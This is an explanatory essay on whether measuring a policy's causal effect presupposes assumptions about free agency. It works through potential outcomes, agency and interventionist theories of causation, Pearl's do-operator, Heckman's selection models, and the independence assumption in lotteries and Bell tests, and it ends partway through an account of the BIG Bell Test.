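# Can the Causal Effect of a Policy on Outcomes Be Measured Without Assumptions About What Agency Is?

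## The question and the ideas it needs

The causal effect of a policy is the difference between what happens under that policy and what would have happened under some alternative. Economists estimate such effects for taxes and training schemes, medical researchers do so for treatments, and voters roughly guess at them each time they reward or punish a government. Philosophers have asked what this comparison assumes. It may assume that the chooser could have done otherwise, that there is a fact about how things would have gone, or at least that there is a boundary between the chooser and the surrounding world. If it does, nobody can measure what a policy did without first taking a side in old philosophical disputes.

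The United States economy grew at more than 6% a year during Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president. Berry and Fowler (2021) open *Leadership or luck?* with this record and ask how much credit Truman deserves, since other factors might have produced much the same growth without him. In some countries, a leader's claim to power may depend partly on how much credit the leader deserves for growth. According to Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, fast growth is part of the case made for the rule of Deng Xiaoping in China, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda, often to foreign donors as well as to people at home.

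A record like Truman's raises two questions. How much difference did the president's policies make? And what would show that the president rather than the circumstances produced the result?

Measuring how much difference a policy makes requires different evidence from explaining a past result. Someone who asks how much difference a policy makes can compare many cases with and without it, even before adopting it. Someone who asks what produced the growth of Truman's second term starts from a result that has already happened and works back to its source. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, separates the "effects of causes" from the "causes of effects" and concentrates on effects, because statistics can contribute most to measuring them. Pearl's *Comment* (2000) on an article by the statistician Philip Dawid repeats Dawid's illustration of the contrast. A drug trial can answer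 "Will it help if I take aspirin?" The question "My headache has gone; is it because I took aspirin?" is harder, because headaches also go away by themselves, and the sufferer cannot learn from the trial's averages whether this one would have.

### Basic terms

A central bank that sets interest rates can supply an example for each term.

- A *policy* is a rule for which act to take in each situation: "raise the interest rate by a quarter point whenever inflation passes 4%".
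- An *act* is one application of the rule: the quarter-point rise that the bank announces one March.
- The *environment* is everything that affects the outcome other than the choices under study, including chance and other people's reactions: the oil price, the harvest, the way lenders respond to the announcement.
- The *realised outcome* is what in fact happened: inflation of 3% a year later.
- A *causal effect* is the difference between the outcomes, or the distributions of outcomes, that two policies or acts would bring about in the same setting: 3% inflation with the rise against 5% without it, an effect of minus two points.
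- A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in an actual case had something been different: "had the bank left the rate alone that March, inflation would have reached 5%".
- A *confounder* is something that influences both the choice and the outcome and so makes them vary together: a jump in the oil price pushes up inflation and also prompts the bank to act, so that rate rises and high inflation keep company even if each rise brings inflation down.

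Every causal effect is relative to an alternative, the *reference policy*. Holland observes that "A causes B" almost always means that A causes B compared with some other condition, such as the absence of A. For Truman, the alternative might be Thomas Dewey, who lost the 1948 election, or Truman with a smaller budget. The effect could differ between the two even though the growth record is the same. This causes the most trouble for the backward-looking question. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that one can construct the comparison world in various ways, which leaves the truth of the counterfactual ambiguous.

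When the comparison is between whole rules, Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, takes the average outcome Y across a population under each policy and subtracts:

effect of policy p relative to policy p′ = E_p(Y) − E_p′(Y)

Here E stands for the average. The people a policy affects usually have choices of their own. Mexico's PROGRESA programme, one of Heckman's examples, paid families to encourage schooling, but the families still decided who went to school. Heckman also distinguishes realised outcomes from anticipated ones, since people choose based on forecasts that may turn out wrong.

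### Why a single case never shows its own effect

In *Problem of causal inference*, part of an online statistics textbook, a patient named Joyce would live another four years with the standard treatment and one year after a new operation. The effect of the operation on Joyce is a loss of three years. But she can have only one of the two. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four years, but they never find out how long she would have lived after the operation.

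A unit is whatever the treatment acts on, such as a patient, a town, or a country in a given decade. Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have under the treatment, and Y(0) is its outcome under the control. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so the effect on it can't be observed either. Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. Better instruments would not solve it, and a larger sample would not solve it by itself, because each new unit is also missing one of its two values.

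Holland explains that people still draw causal conclusions about single cases by assuming that something stayed the same. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been going on and off by itself. A laboratory scientist prepares two samples to be alike in every way that seems to matter and uses one to fill in the missing value for the other. Holland calls this the scientific solution. It helps little with Truman, because there was no second United States to leave untreated, and the country in 1948 was too different from the country in 1952 to be a good substitute.

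What Holland calls the statistical solution gives up the single case and aims at an average. Imagine four towns and a subsidy for new businesses, with both outcomes on view as they never are in life:

| Town | Growth with subsidy (%) | Growth without subsidy (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | +1 |

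The average effect is one point, and it equals the average with the subsidy minus the average without it. In symbols:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

This algebra makes measurement possible because a researcher can estimate E[Y(1)] from some towns and E[Y(0)] from others, without observing both Y(1) and Y(0) for any one town.

The measured gap then depends heavily on which towns get the subsidy. Suppose A and B, which have better prospects anyway, are the towns that apply. The researcher sees average growth of 5.5% with the subsidy and 1.5% without it, a gap of four points, although the true average effect is one point. The towns' underlying prospects are a confounder. Suppose instead that a lottery picks two of the four towns. A single draw may still mislead, since the gap can range from minus two to plus four points, but the average across the six possible draws is exactly one point.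 With hundreds of towns, a single draw would very probably land close to the truth. The lottery creates *statistical independence of the choice*, which means that knowing whether a town got the subsidy does not help a researcher predict the other causes of its growth.

The subsidy gave town C two points and town D nothing, so the average effect of one point describes neither town. Holland warns that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however accurate the estimate. This problem applies to anyone interested in Truman in particular. Berry and Fowler accept that they cannot estimate any individual leader's effect with statistical confidence, and ask instead whether leaders in general differ from one another.

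### Four commitments about agency

The four towns are not obviously agents, and the arithmetic would be the same for plots of land. The word "would" raises the philosophical question. In Holland's model, the critical feature of a cause is that the unit's exposure to it "could have been different". He applies this condition to three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. "Because her teacher coached her" meets it, since the teacher might not have done so. "Because she is a woman" fails it in his view, because changing that attribute would change the unit, so the explanation can only be a comparison of women with men. "Because she studied" is harder to classify, because studying is voluntary and an experimenter who prevented it would be measuring the effect of an imposed ban. Holland calls this case "problematical" and does not resolve it. Most policies are more like the studying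 than the coaching, because somebody chose them.

The suspicion that measurement rests on metaphysical commitments about agency can mean any of the following.

(a) *The chooser is free, or originates the act.* Some philosophers explain causation through agency, so that a cause is a means by which a free agent could bring about its effect. They might think that measuring a policy's effect requires this assumption.

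(b) *The outcomes of the options not taken are definite facts.* *On the Role of Counterfactuals in Inferring Causal Effects of Treatments* (2001) restates the statisticians' paired outcomes in terms of the philosopher David Lewis's possible worlds, which might lead a reader to think (b) is necessary.

(c) *The agent is a real unit with a boundary and goals.* Anyone who assigns credit for growth might think so, because they have to decide who is included in the agent being credited. For example, the model that Easterly and Pennings use for national leaders does not include finance ministers or central bank governors separately.

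(d) *More than one future is physically possible.* This will seem necessary to someone who reads "could have been different" as a statement about physics and concludes that no policy has a measurable effect in a deterministic world.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. A device that acts on the decay of a radioactive atom may have several possible futures, yet few people would call it free. A central bank has a legal boundary and an inflation target whether or not its governors have free will. Options that nobody takes can have definite outcomes even where only one future is possible. Pearl writes the outcome as a function, y = f(x, u), where x is the act and u is every other condition that might affect the result. Given u, the function yields one value of y for each x, including acts that nobody performs. Pearl compares this with Laplace's conception of nature, in which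 the laws are deterministic and randomness reflects only our ignorance of the starting conditions.

A commitment may also be needed at one stage of the work but not at another. Heckman separates three tasks: defining a counterfactual, which takes theory and imagination; recovering it from ideal data on a whole population; and estimating it from a real sample. Someone might need possible worlds to define an effect but not to compute its average.

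### Metaphysical and empirical assumptions

A *metaphysical commitment* is an assumption about what exists or is possible that no data could test, even in principle. An assumption is empirical if some possible observation would count against it, even if nobody has made that observation. The literature on causation calls both kinds "untestable", and much of the argument comes from confusing them.

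The researcher who compared towns that applied for the subsidy with towns that did not assumed that applying had nothing to do with a town's prospects. The data in hand cannot confirm this, but a lottery could refute it, for example by showing an average effect of one point where the original comparison showed four. Pearl notes that, in general, researchers can falsify the assumption of no confounding by comparing experimental with non-experimental data. Many researchers never get the chance to run the experiment, so their assumption goes untested, but it is still an empirical one.

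Other assumptions would still be needed however large the trial. Suppose that half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug could do nothing for anybody, or it could cure one half of the patients and prevent the recovery of the other half. The trial would produce the same figures in both cases and in every case in between, so the share of patients whom the drug helps could be anything from zero to 50%. Heckman notes that this matters in politics. To know what proportion of people would do better under one policy than under another, a government needs to know how the two outcomes pair up within each person. Without further assumptions, an experiment shows only the distribution of outcomes under each policy separately.

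Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argued that since we can never observe counterfactual outcomes, we can never check a modelling assumption about them against data, even when our conclusions are sensitive to it. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, partly agrees, using Karl Popper's test that a statement is scientific only if some observation could falsify it. Claims about how the outcomes pair up are metaphysical by that test, but claims about either distribution alone are not, since the trial above would refute the claim that 70% of patients recover with the drug.

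Pearl would count more claims as testable. He suggests following the same people through a series of headaches to check whether those who recovered after taking aspirin once are more likely than average to benefit from it the next time. The check works only if people's constitutions do not change between headaches, but Pearl holds that this too is testable in principle. If he is right, some claims about pairs of potential outcomes are empirical, though testing them requires an added assumption about stability. His reply is much stronger for headaches, which recur, than for a presidency.

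Some causal quantities cannot be measured even with a wide range of experiments. Ding's example is the outcome a person would have if they received a treatment while some intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without the treatment. A job training programme, for instance, might improve people's mental health partly by raising their confidence in looking for work. To isolate the rest of the effect, researchers would have to train a person while holding their confidence at its untrained level, which they cannot observe once the training has begun. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object to the common assumption in causal modelling that the unobserved error terms are independent of one another, because it lets researchers calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables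 could reveal. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a procedure that takes a counterfactual statement and a diagram of the assumed causes, determines whether physical experiments could yield the statement's probability, and if so provides the formula.

Nobody can observe how the American economy would have grown if Dewey had beaten Truman. But an estimate of that growth would depend on claims about budgets, wars and consumer spending, which evidence from other years and countries could contradict. The claim that Truman was free to choose otherwise cannot be tested in this way unless somebody can name an observation that would have been different if he had not been free.

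## Whether causation presupposes a free agent

Commitment (a), that the chooser is free, would be hard to avoid if the word "cause" had to be explained in terms of free agents. The best-known theory of this kind is in Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 paper *Causation as a Secondary Quality*.

### Causes as means for a free agent

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had a similar idea in the 1970s. *Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020) reconstructs his argument from actions such as opening a window. Someone who believes she can open a window also believes it will stay shut if she does nothing. Von Wright held that people get their idea of what would have happened otherwise from beliefs like this, and that they need the idea to tell a law of nature from a coincidence. He thought that one natural event can cause another when no person is involved, but that nobody would have the concept of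 a cause without the concept of an action.

Menzies and Price turned the link into a definition, which they built up from four premises.

1. A cause is a means. Event A causes a distinct event B just in case bringing about A would be "an effective means by which a free agent could bring about" B.
2. A means is effective if it raises the *agent probability* of the end. This is the probability that B would happen if an agent freely chose to bring about A, written P_A(B). So A is a means to B when P_A(B) > P_not-A(B).
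3. People know what it is to bring something about before they have any concept of a cause. From an early age they do one thing and thereby achieve another, and this experience teaches them the idea directly, much as samples of red teach a child what red looks like.
4. An event that nobody can bring about still counts as a cause if the situation resembles, in its intrinsic and non-causal features, one in which somebody can use such an event as a means.

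Agent probabilities are meant to distinguish causes from signs. In Strandin's example, seeing a man walk into a doctor's office is some evidence that he is ill, but deciding to stay away does not make him healthier. When he treats the visit as his own free choice, he imagines it as starting with his decision, so it is no longer evidence about his health. The third premise is supposed to prevent circularity, since "bringing about" seems to mean causing.

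Even this theory does not require Truman himself to have been free. By its definition, his budgets caused growth if passing such budgets would be an effective means to growth for some free agent. But the theory does need the idea of a free agent to make sense, and free action to pick out the right relationships.

### Three cases

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that a manipulation does not reveal a causal effect just because it is a free action. In one of his cases, low air pressure moves a barometer's dial and also brings storms, but the dial has no effect on the weather. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, and that storms follow 80% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others. If an experimenter sets the dial by tossing a coin, storms follow 45% of the time whichever way it points.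 If the experimenter instead checks the pressure first and freely chooses to set the dial to match, storms follow 80% of the "low" settings and 10% of the "high" ones, so the dial appears to affect the weather.

Nobody forced the experimenter to choose as she did, and her choice may even be free in the stronger sense that nothing in the past determined it, because a person can respond to what she sees without having to. Freedom is therefore not sufficient. The agency theorist could also require that the act be unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. Woodward finds hints of this requirement in Price's earlier work, but he points out that it has nothing to do with what people normally mean by a free action. Central bankers who raise interest rates because the oil price has jumped are in the same position as the experimenter who responded to what she saw.

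Adding this requirement would not be enough either. Suppose an experimenter gives a useless drug to some patients, chosen in a way unrelated to their health, and they recover more often because they expect to. The free act of giving the drug causes recovery, but through the patients' expectations rather than the drug itself. The lottery for the business subsidy has the same weakness if the news of winning encourages local firms. It would correctly measure the effect of awarding the subsidy, but an economist would be wrong to credit the whole effect to the money.

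Menzies and Price raise the remaining case. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and no agent could have produced that friction. Free action is therefore not necessary for causation unless their fourth premise can bring the earthquake under the theory. They appeal to the artificial models in which seismologists move plates. Woodward objects that small models often fail to behave like the large things they imitate, because processes that make no difference at one scale become important at another. A good model must have the same causes at work as the thing it imitates, so the resemblance between them is itself a causal notion.

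An agency theorist could say more simply that the earthquake would not have happened if, impossibly, somebody had held the plates still. Woodward's counterexample is the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms, so no agent could have existed there. The agency theorist would have to explain what we are supposed to imagine when we put a person there.

### Woodward's definition of an intervention

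Woodward keeps the connection between causing and manipulating but drops the agent. In his account, X causes Y if some *intervention* on X would change Y. An intervention I on X, with respect to Y, has to meet four conditions:

- *Sole control.* I is the only cause of X, so whatever normally sets X has lost its influence.
- *No side route.* I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- *No shared cause.* Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is also a cause of I.
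- *Nothing else moved.* I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The experimenter who copies the air pressure onto the dial has sole control of the dial, but the pressure still influences both the setting and the storm. Setting the dial by coin toss would remove this shared cause. The doctor who gives the drug also affects patients through their expectations, and a trial can block that route by giving everyone else an identical dummy pill. For the earthquake, the conditions require a process that would change the friction between the plates without changing anything else that affects earthquakes. It would not matter whether a person or a shift in the Earth's mantle started the process.

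None of the four conditions refers to a person, an intention or freedom. Human acts often meet the conditions, but they do so because of the acts' causes and effects. When a natural process meets the conditions, scientists call it a natural experiment.

Woodward does not require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention, or even that it be physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the oceans directly. He thinks the causal claim is sound because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone changed. Economists seldom have a theory that reliable, so for policies it matters much more whether something close to an intervention has actually happened.

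All four conditions in the definition use the idea of causing, so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks that idea, and Woodward gives up on reducing causation to something else. He denies that this makes the account empty. To find out whether X causes Y, a researcher must know what caused the intervention and what else it affected, but need not already know whether X causes Y. If she did, she could not learn the answer from an experiment. Strandin argues that the definition is viciously circular and so fails to say what causation is, but he keeps part of it as a true account of how people learn about causes by manipulating things.

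The part that Strandin keeps is enough for measuring a policy's effect. A researcher has to know whether a particular policy change meets the conditions, and evidence can bear on that. For example, the researcher can find out whether the experimenter looked at the pressure, or whether firms became more confident before any money arrived. These are empirical assumptions in the previous section's sense.

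### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl expresses a similar idea as an operation on equations. His models contain one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an error term U for everything left out. A model of the barometer could be:

pressure = U₁

reading = f(pressure, U₂)

storm = g(pressure, U₃)

To represent an intervention that sets the reading to "low", Pearl deletes the second equation, writes "reading = low" in its place and leaves the others alone. He writes the intervention as do(reading = low). The storm equation does not contain the reading, so nothing happens to the weather. With the numbers used above and an accurate barometer:

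P(storm | reading = low) = 80%

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm) = 45%

The first line gives the chance of a storm for someone who sees a low reading, and the second gives it for someone who makes the reading low. Pearl calls the whole distribution P(Y | do(x)) the causal effect of x. Woodward prefers to subtract one setting from another, which isolates what X contributes from what the other causes of Y contribute:

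E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | do(x′)]

This is Heckman's comparison of two policies in different notation, and it holds for a given set of background circumstances.

Nobody performs the deletion in Pearl's model, and Pearl need not say what could bring it about, so his operator is more permissive than Woodward's definition. Woodward imagines a variable that takes the value "kitten" or "lizard" and an equation that makes kittens warm-blooded. The operator can set the variable to either value, which would make being a kitten a cause of warm blood. Under Woodward's stricter version, it counts as a cause only if we have a coherent idea of turning a kitten into a lizard. Holland's doubts about "because she is a woman" are similar. Tax rates and subsidies easily pass both tests.

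### Causation from the point of view of someone who acts

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, accepts Woodward's point that free actions are not always interventions, but does not think it refutes the agency theory. People start by trusting their eyes about colour and later learn to allow for odd lighting, but colour is still a quality we understand through human vision. Likewise, he thinks people start by treating their own actions as interventions and learn when not to.

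His larger change is to the purpose of the theory, which is now to explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms rather than to define causation. He calls this anthropology rather than metaphysics. The charge of circularity then loses its force, because an anthropologist may use causal language to describe how early humans acquired the concept, as long as they did not already need the concept to acquire it. They had to be agents without having to think of themselves that way.

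Price also argues that the earthquake is as much a problem for Woodward as for him. Everyone extends causal claims to places where nobody will intervene, such as the inside of the sun. If physical symmetries justify Woodward in doing this, they justify the agency theorist too. Price thinks causation depends on our point of view more than Woodward allows. He imagines agents in a region of the universe where time's arrow points the other way. They would describe what we call effects as causes, and neither they nor we would be mistaken. He compares this to the word "foreigner", which people on each side of a border correctly apply to those on the other. According to Strandin, Menzies by contrast wrote in a 2006 review of Woodward's book that many of its criticisms had persuaded him, and that a general notion of intervention was better than one tied to human beings.

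If Price is right, those who use the concept of a cause must be agents, but the people whose policies they study need not be free. His argument gives two economists who agree about which way time runs no reason to disagree about a subsidy. Viewpoint does affect them in a milder way, because causal judgements depend, as Woodward concedes, on which alternatives people take seriously. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought some. An economist can deal with this problem by stating the reference policy, and the size of the effect relative to that policy is then an empirical question.

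In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Alison Fernandes (2016) gives deliberation an even more central place. She argues that A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in a proper deliberation, would be good evidence that B will happen. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if her decision to take it, made in order to stay dry, would be adequate grounds for believing that she will. Fernandes objects that Woodward explains causation and control in the same terms, and so cannot say why anyone who wants control should care about causes. Her own account involves a modest kind of freedom. While Tamsin is deliberating, her beliefs must not settle what she will decide, and her decision, once made, must settle what she will do. This could be true even if physics had fixed the decision long ago.

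Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, starts from the same practical need but does not include a deliberator in the definition. A law that predicted the whole future of a car engine from its present state would be little use to a mechanic, who wants to know what will happen if she changes one part. Causal knowledge tells her what would follow if that part were cut off from its usual influences and allowed to vary. Ismael defines interventions without reference to human action, but adds that human actions are an important class of them, because the will often breaks the link between what we do and what happened before.

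### Papineau's account

David Papineau disagrees about how often this happens. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, considers parents who are choosing a school. Household wealth improves children's exam results and also makes an expensive school more likely, so the parents' choice is not an intervention, however freely they make it. Suppose that half of all families are wealthy, that 80% of wealthy families and 20% of the others pick expensive schools, and that pass rates are as follows:

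| | Expensive school | Ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy family | 90% | 80% |
| Other family | 60% | 50% |
| All families | 84% | 56% |

The overall gap is 28 points, but the expensive school adds only ten points for either kind of family. Papineau measures the average effect of an action A on a result R by comparing like with like, where O stands for the other causes of R, and then weighting by how common each value of O is:

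average effect = Σ P(O) × [P(R | A, O) − P(R | not-A, O)]

If people's actions were generally interventions, researchers could ignore confounders and simply compare those who acted with those who did not. Woodward's favourite example of a reliable action is flipping a switch in an unfamiliar house to see which light it controls. Most policies are more like choosing a school, because governments act in response to conditions that also affect the outcomes.

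Papineau's main question is why researchers can learn about causes from correlations at all. Suppose that anxiety and weight are uncorrelated among British adults, and that each is correlated with high blood pressure. If no common cause is missing from the data, researchers may conclude that anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure. The correlations somehow show which way the influence runs. To explain this, he writes down the equations that a medical researcher might use:

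weight = e_W

anxiety = e_A

blood pressure = a × weight + b × anxiety + e_B

Each e is a noise term, which stands for enough further detail to fix the value exactly. Algebra alone gives these equations no direction, because one can rearrange them so that weight depends on blood pressure:

weight = (1/a) × blood pressure + e*, where e* = −(b/a) × e_A − (1/a) × e_B

The noise terms were independent in the original system, but in the new one they overlap. Blood pressure now comes first, so its noise term is a × e_W + b × e_A + e_B, which shares two terms with e*. Papineau proposes that causation consists in this kind of order, so that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a chain of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent. Two quantities governed by such laws can be correlated only if some noise term affects both, which is why a correlation is evidence of a causal connection.

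This account explains causation without using causal terms, which Woodward's does not attempt, and it needs no agents to do so. It is also less secure than Woodward's. Papineau admits that one can contrive equations with independent noise terms that contradict the true causal order. He would exclude them by adding requirements, such as that the equations express genuine laws, but he leaves the detailed defence to a forthcoming book.

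Papineau thinks interventionism adds little. For him, saying that A would be correlated with R if an intervention produced A is only a technical way of saying that A and R are correlated once the other causes of R are held fixed. He also raises an old example against Woodward. Birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which cause clots too. If the two influences cancelled exactly, giving women the pill would leave the number of clots unchanged. Woodward answers that the pill would have no total effect but would still be a contributing cause, which a second intervention that held pregnancy fixed would reveal. Papineau doubts that this works in general. The dispute matters for a theory of causation, but a health ministry that asked how many clots its policy had added would still correctly find that it had added none.

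### Which commitments each position carries

| Position | A free chooser | Definite outcomes of options not taken | The agent as a real unit | More than one possible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies and Price (1993) | Yes, but possibly an imagined one | No, probabilities are enough | Yes, an agent with aims | Depends on what "free" means |
| Price | No, but users of the concept must be agents | No | Only among users of the concept | No |
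| Woodward | No | Facts about what would happen, if only on average | No | No |
| Pearl's do-operator | No | No, distributions are enough | No | No |
| Fernandes | Only in the sense that belief leaves the decision open | No, evidence is enough | Yes, a deliberator | No |
| Ismael | No | Only relative to a chosen model | No | No |
| Papineau | No | Only where laws are deterministic | No | No |

Pearl's account requires a boundary between the modelled system and what lies outside it, but the boundary need not be drawn around an agent. If a model included the whole universe, he writes, causality would disappear, because "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction". Something outside the model has to set the values of its variables. The boundary can go around an engine or an economy, and Ismael adds that modellers draw it in different places for different purposes without contradicting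 one another.

Ismael also explains that her account does not need an open future, because each variable has only one actual value and the variation that a causal claim describes is hypothetical. Papineau goes further and builds his theory on deterministic laws, although he expects causal inference methods to still work in a world with quantum chance. He is not sure that there would be any fact in such a world about what would have happened in a single case. His formula for the average effect does not need one, because in that case it averages the chances that each action would produce the result.

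## What a choice must be independent of

When parents freely choose a school, researchers can misjudge the school's effect because the choice is not statistically independent of the other causes of the outcome. A lottery for business subsidies, in which nobody chooses the winners, has this independence, so on average it gives the correct estimate of the subsidies' effect.

### Why a lottery works

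Let T be 1 for a town that gets the subsidy and 0 for a town that does not. The argument has four steps.

1. Each town reveals only one of its two outcomes, so its observed growth is Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0).
2. Average growth is therefore E[Y(1) | T = 1] among the subsidised towns and E[Y(0) | T = 0] among the rest. The vertical bar means "among towns where".
3. If T is independent of Y(1) and Y(0), the subsidised towns have the same average Y(1) as all the towns together, and the others have the same average Y(0) as all the towns together. So E[Y(1) | T = 1] = E[Y(1)], and E[Y(0) | T = 0] = E[Y(0)].
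4. Subtracting one from the other gives E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which is the average effect.

Only the third step places a condition on the choice, which is that it be independent. It doesn't matter whether a person, a coin or a computer sets T, or whether the laws of physics had already determined its value.

The first step also involves an assumption, but it is about outcomes. Heckman calls it policy invariance. Under this assumption, a subsidised town grows at the same rate however it got the subsidy and whoever else got one. This would be false if subsidised firms took customers from the next town. Heckman cites evidence against the assumption in real programmes, so it is empirical.

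When the choice is not independent, the same algebra shows the size of the error:

observed gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

The first term is the average effect on the towns that got the subsidy. The bracket is the gap that would have existed between the two groups without the subsidy. When towns A and B applied, the effect on them was one point and the existing gap was 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 points, which add up to the misleading difference of four points.

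### Determined choices and free ones

Suppose a ministry lists several hundred towns alphabetically, matches each one with a digit of π, and subsidises the towns with odd digits. The list and the digits determine every choice, and anyone with a computer could work them out in advance. Comparing growth in the subsidised and unsubsidised towns would still be sound, because the digits of π have nothing to do with local growth. Computers usually make "random" numbers in a similar way, by a fixed calculation from a starting value, and such numbers are called pseudo-random.

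Now suppose that an official who knows the four towns well freely chooses to give the subsidy to C and D because she expects them to struggle. The subsidised towns grow by 2.5% and the others by 4.5%, so the subsidy appears to reduce growth by two points, when on average it adds one. The comparison fails for the same reason as with the barometer. She chose the towns based on what she knew about them, and the comparison would fail even if she had not chosen freely.

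The π method could also fail if someone who had looked up the digits arranged the list to favour a particular town. A researcher can check for this by finding out who drew up the list and whether the two groups were growing at similar rates before the subsidy began.

Independence does not require commitment (d), that more than one future is physically possible. Things can be independent of each other even in a deterministic world, where everything has causes that go back to the same beginning. *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?* (Baas and Le Bihan, 2020) gives the example of a Galton board, in which balls fall through rows of pegs, bounce left or right at each one and collect in boxes at the bottom. In Newton's physics, the way a ball enters the board fixes its whole path, but Detlef Dürr and Stefan Teufel still derived statistical independence for the board from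 typical starting conditions of the universe. Very unusual conditions would destroy it, for example if every ball entered at exactly the same point.

### People who choose by what they expect to gain

Governments seldom hand out benefits by lottery, and people usually join a scheme because they expect to do well out of it. In Heckman's model of such choices, a person takes the treatment when

E(Y(1) | I) − E(C | I) − E(Y(0) | I) ≥ 0

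where I is what the person knows at the time and C is the cost. Suppose that applying for the subsidy costs a town the equivalent of 1.5 points of growth, and that all four towns forecast correctly. Only C, which gains two points, will apply. An economist who compares C's growth of 3% with the average of 3.7% in the other towns will conclude that the subsidy did harm. An economist who somehow discovered C's true gain would still be wrong to expect two points elsewhere, because the average town gains only one.

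Comparing towns that look alike solves the problem only if the economist can see everything relevant that the towns acted on. Heckman points out that this is a strong assumption, because people may know things about themselves that an analyst never discovers. He instead models the choice as well as the outcome. One equation gives growth with the subsidy, another gives growth without it, and a third gives the cost of applying. Each has an error term for what the economist cannot see, and the error terms may be related, so towns with unusually good prospects can also be especially keen to apply.

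Such a model is easier to estimate when something makes applying harder or easier but doesn't affect growth in any other way. For example, one region might use a much longer application form than another for purely historical reasons. Refusals are also useful. Heckman complains that statisticians treat people who don't take up a treatment as a problem, when their refusal is evidence about what they wanted.

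In the model, people's forecasts and preferences determine what they do, so it does not assume free will. Much of the model can be tested. For example, a researcher could run one lottery among towns that wanted the subsidy and another among towns that did not, and check whether the first group gained more. Heckman calls all such models provisional and expects researchers to test them against data. Some parts are harder to check. Early versions assumed that the error terms followed a bell curve, which later work relaxed, and any claim about how one town's two error terms are related faces the pairing problem described earlier. But these are assumptions about outcomes, and the economist would still need them if a computer program filled in every application.

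### What a Bell test measures

Physics provides the hardest case, because some physicists deny that independence holds. The dispute is about a theorem that John Bell published in 1964. Chen (2020), in *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism*, gives a simple version. A calcium atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each meets a polariser, a filter that either lets it through or absorbs it. Experimenters can turn each polariser to 0, 30 or 60 degrees. A pair of photons "agrees" if both pass or both are absorbed. Quantum mechanics makes three predictions, which experiments have confirmed:

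- With both polarisers at the same angle, every pair agrees.
- With the polarisers 30 degrees apart, 25% of pairs disagree.
- With the polarisers 60 degrees apart, 75% of pairs disagree.

Suppose that nothing done to one photon can instantly affect the other. Since the photons always agree when the angles are the same, each pair must carry a fixed response to every angle from the start, such as "pass at 0, pass at 30, absorbed at 60". Physicists call whatever fixes these responses a *hidden variable*, written λ.

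A pair whose response at 0 differs from its response at 60 must change between 0 and 30 or between 30 and 60. Only 25% of pairs change over each interval, so at most 50% can differ between 0 and 60. The experiments find 75%. Local hidden variables, which involve no instant influence at a distance, therefore cannot explain the results.

This argument relies on an assumption like the one about the towns. Experimenters can measure each pair at only one combination of angles, so the three percentages come from three different batches of photons. Combining them is legitimate only if each batch is a fair sample of all the pairs. If x and y are the two settings, the condition is:

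P(λ | x, y) = P(λ)

Chen shows what could happen without this independence. Suppose three quarters of the pairs that meet polarisers at 0 and 60 degrees happen to be of a kind that gives different results at those two angles. In the other two batches, three quarters of the pairs are of a kind that gives the same result at every angle. Every prediction then comes true without any instant influence.

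Bell called the settings "free variables", which in mathematics means inputs that a theory takes from outside instead of calculating. He also wrote of "free willed experimenters", and in a 1985 BBC interview he said that giving up independence would mean "the complete absence of free will". Other physicists adopted the phrase "free will". *Optimal free-will on one side in reproducing the singlet correlation* (2012) uses "no lack of free will" for the case where the distribution of λ is the same for every setting, regardless of who or what chose the setting.

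Bell did not think the choice had to be human. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) quotes a 1990 paper in which he expected a serious theory to allow pseudo-randomness in complicated systems such as computers, which would make their outputs "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand".

### The BIG Bell Test

Bell had considered letting people choose the settings, but this was impractical in the 1970s. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes how the BIG Bell Test did it on 30 November 2016. About 100,000 people were recruited to play an online game in which they typed zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could while a program tried to predict their next digit. They produced 97,347,490 binary choices, which servers sent to 12 laboratories on five continents. The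 laboratories used them to set the equipment in 13 experiments on photons, atoms and superconducting devices.

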